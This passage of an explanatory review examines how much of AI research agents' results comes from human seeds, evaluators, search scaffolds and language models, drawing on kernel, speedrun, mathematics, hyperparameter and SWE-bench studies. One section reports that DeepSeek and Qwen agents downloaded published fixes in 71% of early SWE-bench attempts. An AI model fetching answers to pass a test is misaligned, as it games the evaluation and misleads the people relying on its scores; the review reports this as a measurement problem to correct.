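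Of the last two arms, one adds a diagnosis of why a kernel failed or what is slowing it down, and the other adds an experience library, a collection of optimization advice that grows during the search. The library is another human input because it starts with principles that the researchers took mainly from NVIDIA's documentation. Adding the library raised the average Level 2 speedup from 1.17 to 2.85. Most of that increase came from a few very large speedups, since the number of kernels that beat PyTorch rose only from 86 to 90.

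The researchers tested diagnosis and the library only with AutoTriton's kernels. Diagnosis might help most when the starting kernels are broken, in which case it could replace much of the seed's contribution. To find out, an evaluator would also have to run the full system without specialist seeds. With GPT-5.4, Qwen-3.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of DeepSeek-V3, the system wrote correct kernels for 98% to 100% of Level 2 problems and beat PyTorch on 61 to 64. But all of these runs started from AutoTriton's kernels, so they don't show whether a stronger model needs the seeds less. Huang, Chen and colleagues report a single figure for each arm and no variation between runs, so small differences in the results table may be noise.

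### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun provides a long series of human-written machine learning seeds of increasing quality. Competitors in this public contest try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible. They cut the time from 45 minutes in June 2024 to less than 3 minutes by May 2025, and published the code for every record.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka et al., 2025) turns this history into 19 tasks. In each, an agent starts with the code for one record and tries to match the next. The score is the fraction of the human reduction in training time between the two records that the agent recovers.

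The agents worked either with no hints or with hints describing what people had changed, given as pseudocode, a plain-language summary, a short paper or a combination of these. The benchmark comprised 6,840 runs across four models, five scaffolds and three repetitions. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered at least 40% with pseudocode, and 46% in the best case with all three hints. So the agents recovered less than half of the human improvement even with a strong seed and a description of the answer.

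Hints did not always help. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, probably because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs. *InnovatorBench* (2025) also found mixed results when it gave an agent the correct solution to research tasks. Scores rose on tasks that involved designing a training objective but fell on data preparation tasks, where the agent often failed to implement the solution. *D2K-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark with newer models, found that expert design guidance increased the share of GPU kernels that were both correct and substantially faster than the baseline.

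Zhao and colleagues also gave o3-mini all three hints and had it work through the records in order, building on its own code instead of the human record each time. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup. On the next task it recovered about 20%, compared with about 60% when it started from the human code. One task later, it recovered nothing. Some of this loss came from starting with code that was already slower than the human record it replaced. The loss doesn't appear in the usual version of the benchmark, because the agent gets a fresh human seed for every task.

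These models are now old, and later agents have improved on the human records. The size of their gains depends heavily on where they started. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 started from a weak baseline and cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, a 45% reduction. *Aster* (2026) started from the record at the time, 96.8 seconds, and cut it to 95.2, a reduction of less than 2%. The first agent's final program was still about 12 times slower than Aster's starting point. The two systems used different methods, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the starting point. METR (2026) counted four official records between late 2025 and early 2026 that credit an AI agent alongside a person, and judged the agents' contributions "relatively shallow".

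The competition also has a track that counts training steps instead of time and allows changes mainly to the optimizer, the part of the program that updates the model's weights. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) used the track's official, well-tuned baseline of 3,325 steps as its seed, so that the agent couldn't make large gains just by adjusting settings. On the same track, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Claude Code with Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, after two coding agents had made about 10,000 training runs between them. That is 12% fewer steps than the official baseline, but only 2% fewer than the 2,990 that people had already achieved.

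## Putting simpler search methods in the agent's place

Removing the seed shows how much the human-written program contributed. The reverse test keeps the seed, formulation, evaluator and budget but replaces the agent with a much simpler search method. If the simpler method does as well, the agent's result is no evidence that its added complexity helps. The result may still be a discovery, because a new arrangement of spheres is valid however it was found. Gideoni and colleagues think researchers have often skipped this comparison because their papers introduce a search method and present its discoveries at the same time, so the discoveries seem to be evidence that the method works.

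An evaluator who replaces the agent with a simple method that calls the same language model tests only the scaffold. To test whether the search needed a language model at all, the evaluator can use a method without one, such as a genetic algorithm.

### Two ways to sample from the same model

Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two methods that use a language model but almost no scaffold.

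*Independent random sampling* sends the model the same prompt repeatedly. Each reply is a complete program. The evaluator runs all the programs, and the best one is kept as the result. The model gets no feedback on its earlier programs.

*Sequential conditioned sampling* starts the same way, with 20 programs. When the model writes the next 20, each prompt also includes three programs and their scores, chosen at random from the previous round's programs that ran without errors. After ten rounds the method starts again from nothing. The model can learn from earlier attempts, but the method doesn't favor the better ones, whereas ShinkaEvolve and AlphaEvolve prefer high-scoring parents.

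The researchers tested all three methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with the same minimal prompts and a budget of $20 per problem. The table also lists AlphaEvolve's results and the records before it.

| Problem | Better | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.5098 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
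| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.38093 | 0.38092 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance, 16 points | Lower | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
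| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points | Higher | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles | Higher | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on five. Sequential sampling won on four, tied on two and lost on three. So sequential sampling did about as well as ShinkaEvolve, and independent sampling did somewhat worse.

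The main weakness of the comparison is that ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 each time. A single run can be misleading, since ShinkaEvolve's results on circle packing with a minimal prompt were uneven. The models also differed slightly, because the simple methods always called Gemini 2.5 Pro while ShinkaEvolve sometimes used cheaper Gemini 2.5 models. But Gideoni and colleagues tuned some of ShinkaEvolve's settings in its favor, because it wasn't competitive with the defaults. The simple methods were also faster because they can run many programs in parallel. They took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

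### Heuristics, data-science competitions and scaffolds

The simple methods did even better on ALE-Bench, where the task is to write heuristics for optimization problems that are too hard to solve exactly. Each method wrote 50 programs for each of ten problems, and both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve may waste some of its few attempts when it edits part of a file instead of rewriting it, and that building each program on earlier ones may commit it to a poor approach. Fifty programs is a short run for an evolutionary search, so the result may not hold for longer runs.

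The researchers compared the simple methods with AIDE, an agent designed for Kaggle competitions, on ten such competitions. Each method had 24 hours on one GPU. Sequential sampling beat AIDE on six competitions, and independent sampling beat it on two. Almost every program the model wrote had initially crashed on some detail of the data, so the researchers had to add a step to the simple methods in which the model revises each program until it runs. These competitions clearly required feedback from running the code, but not AIDE's memory of past attempts or its preference for the better ones.

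In a fourth test, the methods had to design a scaffold that helps a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, answer questions from a mathematics competition. Majority voting, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer, needs no search, yet it beat the scaffolds from ShinkaEvolve, from an older system called ADAS and from independent sampling. The searches had scored each candidate on only 90 answers, so they tended to pick scaffolds that had scored well by luck. After more thorough testing, a run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating a run of the one from independent sampling. Independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as majority voting only when the researchers retested its most promising candidates on more answers.

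These comparisons reduce the credit due to ShinkaEvolve's scaffold, but not the credit due to the language model. Both simple methods depend on the model for every program they produce, so their results came from the model, the prompt, the formulation and the evaluator. The comparisons don't show how to divide the credit among those four. For at least one problem, the uncertainty inequality, the formulation mattered more than the choice among the three methods.

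### A genetic algorithm instead of a language model

A study of quantum error correction went further and replaced the language model itself. Quantum computers make frequent errors, so engineers protect data with codes that spread k qubits of data over n physical qubits. A code's distance d is the smallest number of physical errors that can corrupt the data undetected. A good code has high k and d for a given n, but raising one tends to lower the other.

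Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, searched for codes that can be described by a pair of short polynomials on a rectangular grid. Their language models edited a Python program, called a generator, rather than the codes themselves. The generator takes the dimensions of a grid and returns candidate pairs of polynomials, so a single edit can express a pattern that applies to grids of every size. The researchers devised this representation and set up the seed program, about 300 lines that already contained several strategies for building codes.

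Two genetic algorithms, which make random changes to candidates and keep the better ones, served as baselines for measuring what the language models added. One worked on the polynomials directly. The other edited the same generators as the language models, but mechanically, by changing numbers and loop limits and by copying, deleting or reordering blocks of code. Each method's score is the sum of the highest k it found on each of eight grids.

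| Method | Evaluations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, untouched | 21,962 | 276 |
| Random polynomials | 80,000 | 299 |
| Genetic algorithm on polynomials | 80,000 | 703 |
| Genetic algorithm on generators | 14,000 | 1,037 |
| Language model, first search | 213,216 | 704 |
| Language models, second search | 15,690 | 464 |
| Language models, third search | 49,699 | 704 |

The genetic algorithm scored 47% more than the best language-model searches with far fewer evaluations. The second search had nearly the same number of evaluations as the genetic algorithm but scored less than half as much.

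Most of the genetic algorithm's lead comes from two grids on which the language models' best generators found no codes. On the other six grids, the genetic algorithm scored 768 and the language models scored 704. The searches had discarded any generator that failed on two small test grids, both with sides that were multiples of 3. Cruz-Benito and colleagues suspect that this filter steered the language models toward patterns that fail on other grids. If so, part of the gap is due to the evaluator.

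A more serious problem is that the winning codes are useless. All the codes that the genetic algorithm settled on have a distance of at most 2, which is enough to detect a single error but not to correct it. The algorithm raised k to its theoretical maximum because k was all that counted. The researchers left distance out of the score because their quick estimates of it had been up to 12 times too high. The language models also found codes with distances of 6 and more. On a combined measure, kd²/n, their best new code in these searches scored 8, while neither genetic algorithm got above 4. (One code scored 12, but it turned out to be two copies of a known code side by side.)

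The researchers also argue that mechanical edits could not have produced one of the language model's ideas. The model identified that the code with the highest k kept the two variables in separate polynomials, and it wrote a new strategy to do this systematically. However, this edit, the model's most inventive, led to poor codes. All codes of this type have distances of 2 or 4 and belong to a family that mathematicians already knew. The model's good codes, with distances of 6 or more, mix both variables in each polynomial, a pattern already present in the seed that people supplied.

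Cruz-Benito and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show whether the search needed a language model. The genetic algorithm received no feedback on distance, while the language models received feedback that was often wrong. A fair test would give both methods reliable distances and the same budget.

### Classical tuning methods on Karpathy's task

Karpathy's autoresearch task allows a more direct comparison because it has a single score and a fixed five minutes of training per experiment. The agent tries to improve a language model with about 50 million parameters. The score is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode one byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Karpathy's agent reached about 0.978 in fewer than 100 experiments. Besides the 11% speedup on a larger model, Kahn reports that Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, ran the agent overnight on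 company data and got a 19% improvement from 37 experiments.

Karpathy's reply to critics who brought up AutoML addressed one branch of it, neural architecture search. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tested another, hyperparameter optimization. It leaves the code alone and adjusts its settings, such as the number of layers or the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step.

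They wrote a program that collected every named constant at the top level of Karpathy's script, which gave 14 settings. Then they chose a range for each by hand and ran four classical methods:

- Random search picks values at random.
- TPE estimates which values are typical of good and bad results, and tries values more typical of the good ones.
- SMAC trains a model to predict the score from the settings.
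- CMA-ES draws settings from a cloud of likely values, then moves and reshapes the cloud toward those that did well.

These methods also had human help. Karpathy had chosen which settings to name and had given them sensible starting values, and the researchers had set search ranges that excluded absurd values.

Every method started from Karpathy's default settings, which scored about 0.991, and had 24 hours of training time on one GPU. The table shows the average best score over three runs, with standard deviations.

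| Method | What it changes | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of CMA-ES and Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 |
| Hybrid of CMA-ES and Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Any code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 |
| SMAC | 14 settings | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Any code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 |
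| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that editing code narrows the gap to the classical methods but does not close it. That conclusion is too strong for Opus 4.6, which effectively ties with TPE. TPE's lead is 0.0002, about a tenth of its standard error, and the agent's average is better than those of SMAC and CMA-ES. The tie still changes how to read the original claim, because a standard tuning method, with no language model and no ability to write code, improved the script as much as the agent did. A score near 0.977 on this task is therefore not evidence that a model can do research.

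Restricting the agent to the 14 settings made it worse than random search. With Qwen3.5-27B, it tried values close to the starting ones and barely improved on them. The same model did much better when it could edit the code, so Karpathy was right that the freedom to write code matters to a language-model agent. On this task, though, the classical methods kept up without editing code.

The agents were at a disadvantage because they had no tools and could not look anything up, while Karpathy stressed that his agent had internet access. But the 24 hours did not include the time the language models spent writing, which favored the agents. Frank Hutter, a senior author, helped develop SMAC, but SMAC did worse than both TPE and the Opus agent. The study covers only one task, and models newer than Opus 4.6 may do better.

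The hybrid is the best evidence that the language model added something. It runs CMA-ES, but on 30% of trials it shows the language model the current distribution of likely values and lets it replace the proposed settings. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61. The model changed it to 64, since GPUs handle powers of two more efficiently, and made several other changes, which produced the best score of that run so far. With Opus 4.6, the hybrid beat TPE by 0.0029, a little over twice the standard error, which is suggestive for three runs. But the model's role needs to be limited. When Qwen3.5-27B chose the settings on 80% of trials, the hybrid scored 0.9902, worse than random search.

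### Where simple methods fell short

Simple sampling fails most clearly on the kissing problem. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve placed 593 spheres around a central sphere, one more than the previous record, while both simple methods reached only 438. Gideoni and colleagues note that a model's first answer usually lists the spheres' positions directly rather than extending a known arrangement, so a method that improves its answer over many rounds should have an advantage.

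The gap is far too large to be luck, but it has several possible causes. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge. ShinkaEvolve reached only 402, even though it also improves its programs round by round. The same caution applies to the other problems. AlphaEvolve beat the earlier record on all nine, ShinkaEvolve and sequential sampling on four each, and independent sampling on two. On the second autocorrelation inequality, ShinkaEvolve beat the old record with a $20 budget, and neither simple method did. This is better evidence that elaborate search helps because the budgets were equal, although it comes from only one run.

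Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticEvolve*, tested how much an agent gains from the feedback of its own experiments. The agent edits a program and submits versions to a hidden evaluator. Between submissions, it can write and run experiments, for example by generating test cases and measuring where the program does badly. The researchers ran the same agent with and without this ability, five times each with three language models.

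One task was online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and the program must immediately put each into a bin. The table shows how many more bins the final programs used than a theoretical minimum. The seed, a rule that puts each item in the bin where it leaves the least space, used 6.6% more.

| Model | Agent without experiments | Agent with experiments | OpenEvolve |
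|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.5% | 3.4% | 5.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 6.3% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 6.0% | 3.7% | 6.1% |

The agent with experiments did best with every model, and its advantage held on new test cases. It also had the best average on a second task, scheduling jobs in a workshop. Without experiments, the agent's results did not differ significantly from those of OpenEvolve, a conventional evolutionary search. Gideoni and colleagues similarly found that rearranging the system around a model makes little difference if the model gets no new information.

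Experiments, however, raised the average cost of a bin-packing run from between $0.34 and $0.56 to between $1.08 and $4.48. When Peng and colleagues compared the agent with and without experiments at equal cost, experiments still helped on bin packing. On job scheduling, the agent without experiments led at first, and the experimenting agent caught up only after spending about as much as the other agent's full run cost, or more. An evaluator who counted only submissions would miss the added cost, because the agent's private experiments do not count toward the submission budget.

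Peng and colleagues also tested PySR, a well-established genetic-programming tool that uses no language model, on a task where the agent had to recover 12 scientific equations from data. The agent recovered the structure of 11 with experiments and six without them, while PySR recovered one. A limit on language-model requests could not apply to PySR, so it used settings from an earlier study. Each method had only one run per equation, but a difference of 11 to 1 is hard to explain by chance.

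One of the equations shows how the experiments helped. It describes a population whose growth rate rises and falls over time:

growth = P(a + bP + c sin ωt)

where P is the size of the population and t is time. For a given frequency ω, finding a, b and c is a simple calculation. But when the standard fitting routine had to find ω as well, it settled on a wrong value, and the correct equation looked like a bad one. The agent wrote a script that tried many frequencies, fitted the other three numbers for each and then refined the best. Two of its three parallel searches recovered the exact equation in their first submission. Without experiments, the agent had to test frequencies by submitting them one at a time, and one of its searches reached the answer on submission 107.

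## Separating the model from the scaffold

Replacing an elaborate agent with a simple sampling method tests the agent's scaffold with only one language model. To learn whether the scaffold would help other models, and how much the models themselves differ, an evaluator has to run each of several models in each of several scaffolds and compare the scores. Each entry on an agent leaderboard is the score of one model in one scaffold, because a model can't edit a file or run a test without software around it.

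### The additive model

The simplest description of the grid is an additive model:

score = mean + scaffold effect + model effect

In a table of scores with one cell for each pairing of model and scaffold, a scaffold's effect is the average score of the systems that use it minus the mean of all the cells. A model's effect is calculated the same way from the systems that run it. If every model runs in every scaffold, the evaluator can find these effects by averaging rows and columns. Otherwise, a least-squares fit finds the effects that best match the observed scores.

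The additive model assumes that a scaffold helps every model equally. Suppose model A scores 50 in a plain scaffold and 60 in an elaborate one, while model B scores 40 in the plain one. The additive model predicts 50 for B in the elaborate scaffold. If B scores 58 instead, the interaction is 8 points, because the elaborate scaffold raised A by 10 points and B by 18. Those 8 points can't be credited to B or the scaffold alone, which is why some evaluators split credit with Shapley values, which average each part's contribution over the orders in which the parts could be added.

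In a larger grid, a cell's interaction is its score minus its scaffold's average, minus its model's average, plus the overall average. *Harness-Bench* (2026) calculates this for ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 4.62 points higher in a scaffold called Goose than these averages predict. Removing the model Qwen3.8 from the grid cuts that figure to 1.92. An effect or interaction therefore depends on the other systems in the grid, and it can change when someone adds a model.

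The evaluator also has to decide what counts as the scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines it as three procedures, which choose what the model sees, carry out its actions and determine when to stop. The paper's experiment keeps the tasks, model version, context window and time limit the same across scaffolds. Each scaffold keeps its own prompts, tool formats and retry rules, because the experiment compares these.

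### The SWE-bench leaderboard

The largest public grid comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent receives a code repository and a description of a real problem with it. The repository's tests check the agent's fix. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the grid from the public leaderboard. Only 61 of the 134 submissions named a single identifiable model. These 61 covered 34 scaffolds and 30 models but filled just 55 of the 1,020 possible cells.

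For models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 15.6 percentage points. The median gap between the best and worst model in the same scaffold was 12.0 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 tasks depending on the scaffold, a gap of 29.8 points. The leaderboard's top thirty entries span only 8.8 points.

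To separate the two effects, Liu and colleagues fitted the additive model to 20 connected cells covering ten scaffolds and seven models. The scaffold effects spanned 37.6 points and the model effects 47.9. The fit accounts for 98.9% of the variation in scores, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the additive model has 16 adjustable numbers and only 20 scores to match.

Direct tests show that the effects of model and scaffold do not simply add up. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the scaffold epam-ai-run solved 95 more tasks than the scaffold SWE-agent, but with Claude Sonnet 4 its lead was only 51. In other cases the order of the scaffolds reversed. For example, whether epam-ai-run beat a third scaffold, Agentless, depended on whether the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o. Six of the nine testable interactions between model and scaffold remained significant after correction for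 multiple testing. Subtracting a fixed amount for each scaffold therefore cannot recover a ranking of the models.

These data are observational. Each team chose its own scaffold and model, and may have spent months fitting one to the other. The additive fit cannot separate the effect of that work from the scaffold's general quality. The submissions also date from 2023 to 2025, so the grid mixes early scaffolds with much later ones. A scaffold's name doesn't identify a fixed piece of software, either. Three submissions of epam-ai-run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made on different dates, solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. Liu and colleagues conclude that running the same scaffolds on the same models under controlled conditions would be decisive.

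### The same question as a designed experiment

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran an experiment of this kind on SWE-bench Verified. They put seven models in three scaffolds that programmers use in their daily work: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. They also repeated identical runs to measure how much scores vary by chance. They found that the DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published fix in 71% of early attempts, so they discarded those runs and cut off the agents' internet access.

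On the 45 hardest tasks, the average scores of the three scaffolds were within 1.5 points of one another. The models differed far more. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B passed between 10 and 15 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 between 36 and 38, whichever scaffold they used. Swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, as did rerunning the same system.

With only 45 tasks, a real difference of a dozen points would go undetected about half the time. But Liu and Han also ran four of the models on 445 other tasks. On those tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

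The large effects came from particular pairings of model and scaffold. On the 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. Many of its replies hit the output limit, and OpenCode does not let a model continue a reply that was cut off. On the hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. Costs also depended on the pairing. The most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for some models, but three to four times as much for another. A comparison at equal cost could therefore favor a different scaffold than a comparison at equal numbers of attempts.

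The leaderboard probably shows larger scaffold effects because it includes cruder scaffolds and weaker models. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that the advantage of elaborate scaffolds over mini-SWE-agent generally shrinks as models get stronger, although some models are too weak to use an elaborate scaffold well. A strong model can still be sensitive to its scaffold. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long office-style workflows in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 92% of tasks with Claude Code and 70% with Codex, while GLM-5.1's score varied by less than one point.

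A model doesn't always do best in its developer's own scaffold, so evaluators can't rely on that scaffold to show the model's best result. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared scaffolds on three benchmarks of command-line work. OpenAI's model never got its highest score in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold. Claude did best in Claude Code on two of the benchmarks but did better in OpenHands, an independent scaffold, on the third.

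### Why the published splits disagree

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on scientific research tasks, running GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in two scaffolds for more than 25,000 runs. The tasks came from eight areas, including molecular simulation and working out a molecule's structure from its spectra. The researchers attribute 41.4% of the explained variance in success to the base model and 1.5% to the scaffold.

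Ríos-García and colleagues estimated each model's reasoning ability separately for each area, using its answers to a separate set of test questions. They then used a statistical model to predict success on the tasks from this ability, the task's area and scope, the scaffold and other factors. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that the statistical model explained, and the task's area and scope accounted for another 30.1%. Both percentages exclude the variance left unexplained.

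The scaffolds were also similar. One was ReAct, in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions, and the other used structured tool calls. Both used the same standardized tools, so the scaffold could change little. The models, by contrast, included two released more than a year apart.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found that success varied about as much between scaffolds as between models. They analyzed 29,923 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks, with 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model. In log-odds, a scale that stretches out probabilities near 0% and 100%, the standard deviation was 0.79 for scaffolds, 0.78 for models and 0.36 for their interaction. If a task has a 50% chance of success with an average model and scaffold, replacing either one with one that is a standard deviation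 better raises the chance to about 69%.

The figure for scaffolds is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 1.74. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds appeared on only one benchmark, so the data can hardly distinguish a good scaffold from one that suits its benchmark. Most of the benchmarks pair a general scaffold with a specialist one built for those tasks, so scaffolds should matter more here than in a comparison of two general ones. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues also analysed scaffold effects and found tentative evidence that specialist scaffolds can beat a general one.

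*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fits the additive model to eight AI models and four scaffolds across varied benchmarks. The model effects spanned 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the scaffold effects spanned 0.087.

These studies report three different measures. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it exaggerates the difference between a large effect and a small one. A variance ratio of 41.4 to 1.5 is about 28 to 1, but the ratio of standard deviations is only 5.3 to 1. A range is the gap between the best and the worst, so it tends to grow as more things are compared. If effects follow a normal distribution, the range averages 3.1 standard deviations for ten things and 2.1 for four. The last column of the table uses figures like these to convert each result to a rough ratio of standard deviations.

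| Study | Scaffolds | Measure | Scaffold | Model | Model spread ÷ scaffold spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Ten from a public leaderboard | Range of effects | 37.6 points | 47.9 points | 1.5 |
| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | Four | Range of effects | 0.087 | 0.451 | 3.7 |
| Ríos-García and colleagues | Two simple loops | Share of explained variance | 1.5% | 41.4% | 5.3 |
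| Hardy and colleagues | 13, many of them specialists | Standard deviation in log-odds | 0.79 | 0.78 | 1.0 |

After conversion, the models vary one to about five times as much as the scaffolds, depending on the study. Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from which models, scaffolds and tasks each study included. A study that compares similar scaffolds and very different models will find that models matter most. No single percentage for the model's share applies to every agent.

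### When a ranking of models can be trusted

Hardy and colleagues also measured how stable a benchmark's ranking would be under new conditions. They used reliability, the fraction of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things ranked. Across the nine benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for whole systems, each a fixed pair of model and scaffold, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for the models alone.

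Evaluators can use the same scores to rank systems, each made up of a model and its scaffold, or to rank the models alone. In a ranking of systems, differences between scaffolds are part of what the evaluator wants to measure. In a ranking of models, a scaffold that helps every model equally leaves their order unchanged. But if a scaffold helps some models more than others, the order can depend on which scaffold the evaluator chose.

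Adding tasks does not solve this problem. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark approaches

model variance / (model variance + interaction variance / number of scaffolds)

If the variance from interactions between models and scaffolds equals the variance between models, reliability with one scaffold cannot exceed 0.5, but using four scaffolds raises the limit to 0.8. On Online-Mind2Web, a web browsing benchmark, Hardy and colleagues estimate that adding unlimited tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so these estimates are imprecise. Reliability also falls when the models are closely matched, even if the benchmark is no worse.

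### Kernel and machine-learning agents

Most of this evidence comes from tasks other than searching for faster programs. KernelShift, the kernel benchmark by Huang and colleagues, is closer to that work. They tested four models in three scaffolds each: the developer's own (Claude Code or Codex), a general open-source scaffold called nanobot, and a minimal loop that only passes tool calls back and forth. The table shows the speed of the models' kernels relative to the expert kernels in two libraries.

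| Model | ncnn, developer's scaffold | ncnn, nanobot | ncnn, minimal loop | llama.cpp, developer's scaffold | llama.cpp, nanobot | llama.cpp, minimal loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.57 | 2.60 | 2.31 | 1.78 | 1.71 | 1.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.93 | 2.05 | 2.04 | 1.24 | 1.45 | 1.92 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.82 | 2.16 | 2.00 | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.67 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

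Because speedups multiply, the additive model works best on their logarithms. Averaged this way over the four models, kernels from nanobot were 9% faster than those from the minimal loop on ncnn and 13% slower on llama.cpp. The best model's kernels were 2.4 times as fast as the weakest model's on ncnn and twice as fast on llama.cpp. The scaffold differences are small by comparison but probably real, since repeated runs of one system typically vary by 3% to 5%.

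The scaffold's effect also depends on the model. On llama.cpp, Opus 4.8 beat Sonnet 4.6 by 43% in Claude Code, but the two were about equal in the minimal loop. GPT-5.6 Luna did much worse in Codex than in either of the other scaffolds.

Tools mattered far more than the choice of loop. Without them, Opus 4.8 scored 0.58 on ncnn and 0.32 on llama.cpp, compared with 2.31 and 1.83 in the minimal loop. A model without tools cannot compile, check or time its code. The drop fits the bin-packing results of Peng and colleagues, whose agent did much better when it could run its own experiments. But not every tool was useful. When Huang and colleagues removed only the disassembler, which shows the machine instructions a compiler has produced, GPT-5.6 Luna's average on 32 kernels fell from 1.07 to 1.00. They found that agents rarely used it.

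METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, an early comparison of this type in machine-learning engineering, used RE-Bench to test two models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each in two scaffolds. More recent comparisons usually vary only the model or only the scaffold. The main FML-bench comparison ran six scaffolds with the same model, and the JANUS experiments added a component to Codex without changing its model. Both show how much a scaffold can matter for one model, but not whether another model would benefit as much.

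### Human help or part of the agent

People write most scaffolds, but whether a scaffold counts as human help depends on the claim. If Google says that AlphaEvolve found a better program, the claim is about the whole system, including the archive and the rules for choosing parents. The archive and rules count as human help if somebody cites the same result to show what the language model inside can do.

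*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a score can mislead when the model's contribution isn't separated from the scaffold's. Its benchmark, ComtradeBench, asks an agent to download trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit a clean set. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, but a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the results, while the models only filled in a few blanks.

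The original scorer was also faulty, since it checked the form of a submission and not whether the records were correct. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with one that compared the records with the correct set, but all seven models tested still tied in the original scaffold. The models separated properly only when they also had to make the decisions themselves. In a larger test under these conditions, eight models scored between 0 and 0.974 out of 1.

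Without the scaffold's help, however, the benchmark tested clerical work along with the decisions it was meant to measure. Llama-3.3-70B scored zero because it submitted no valid records, although it had retrieved about 83% of the records when a partial scaffold wrote the file.

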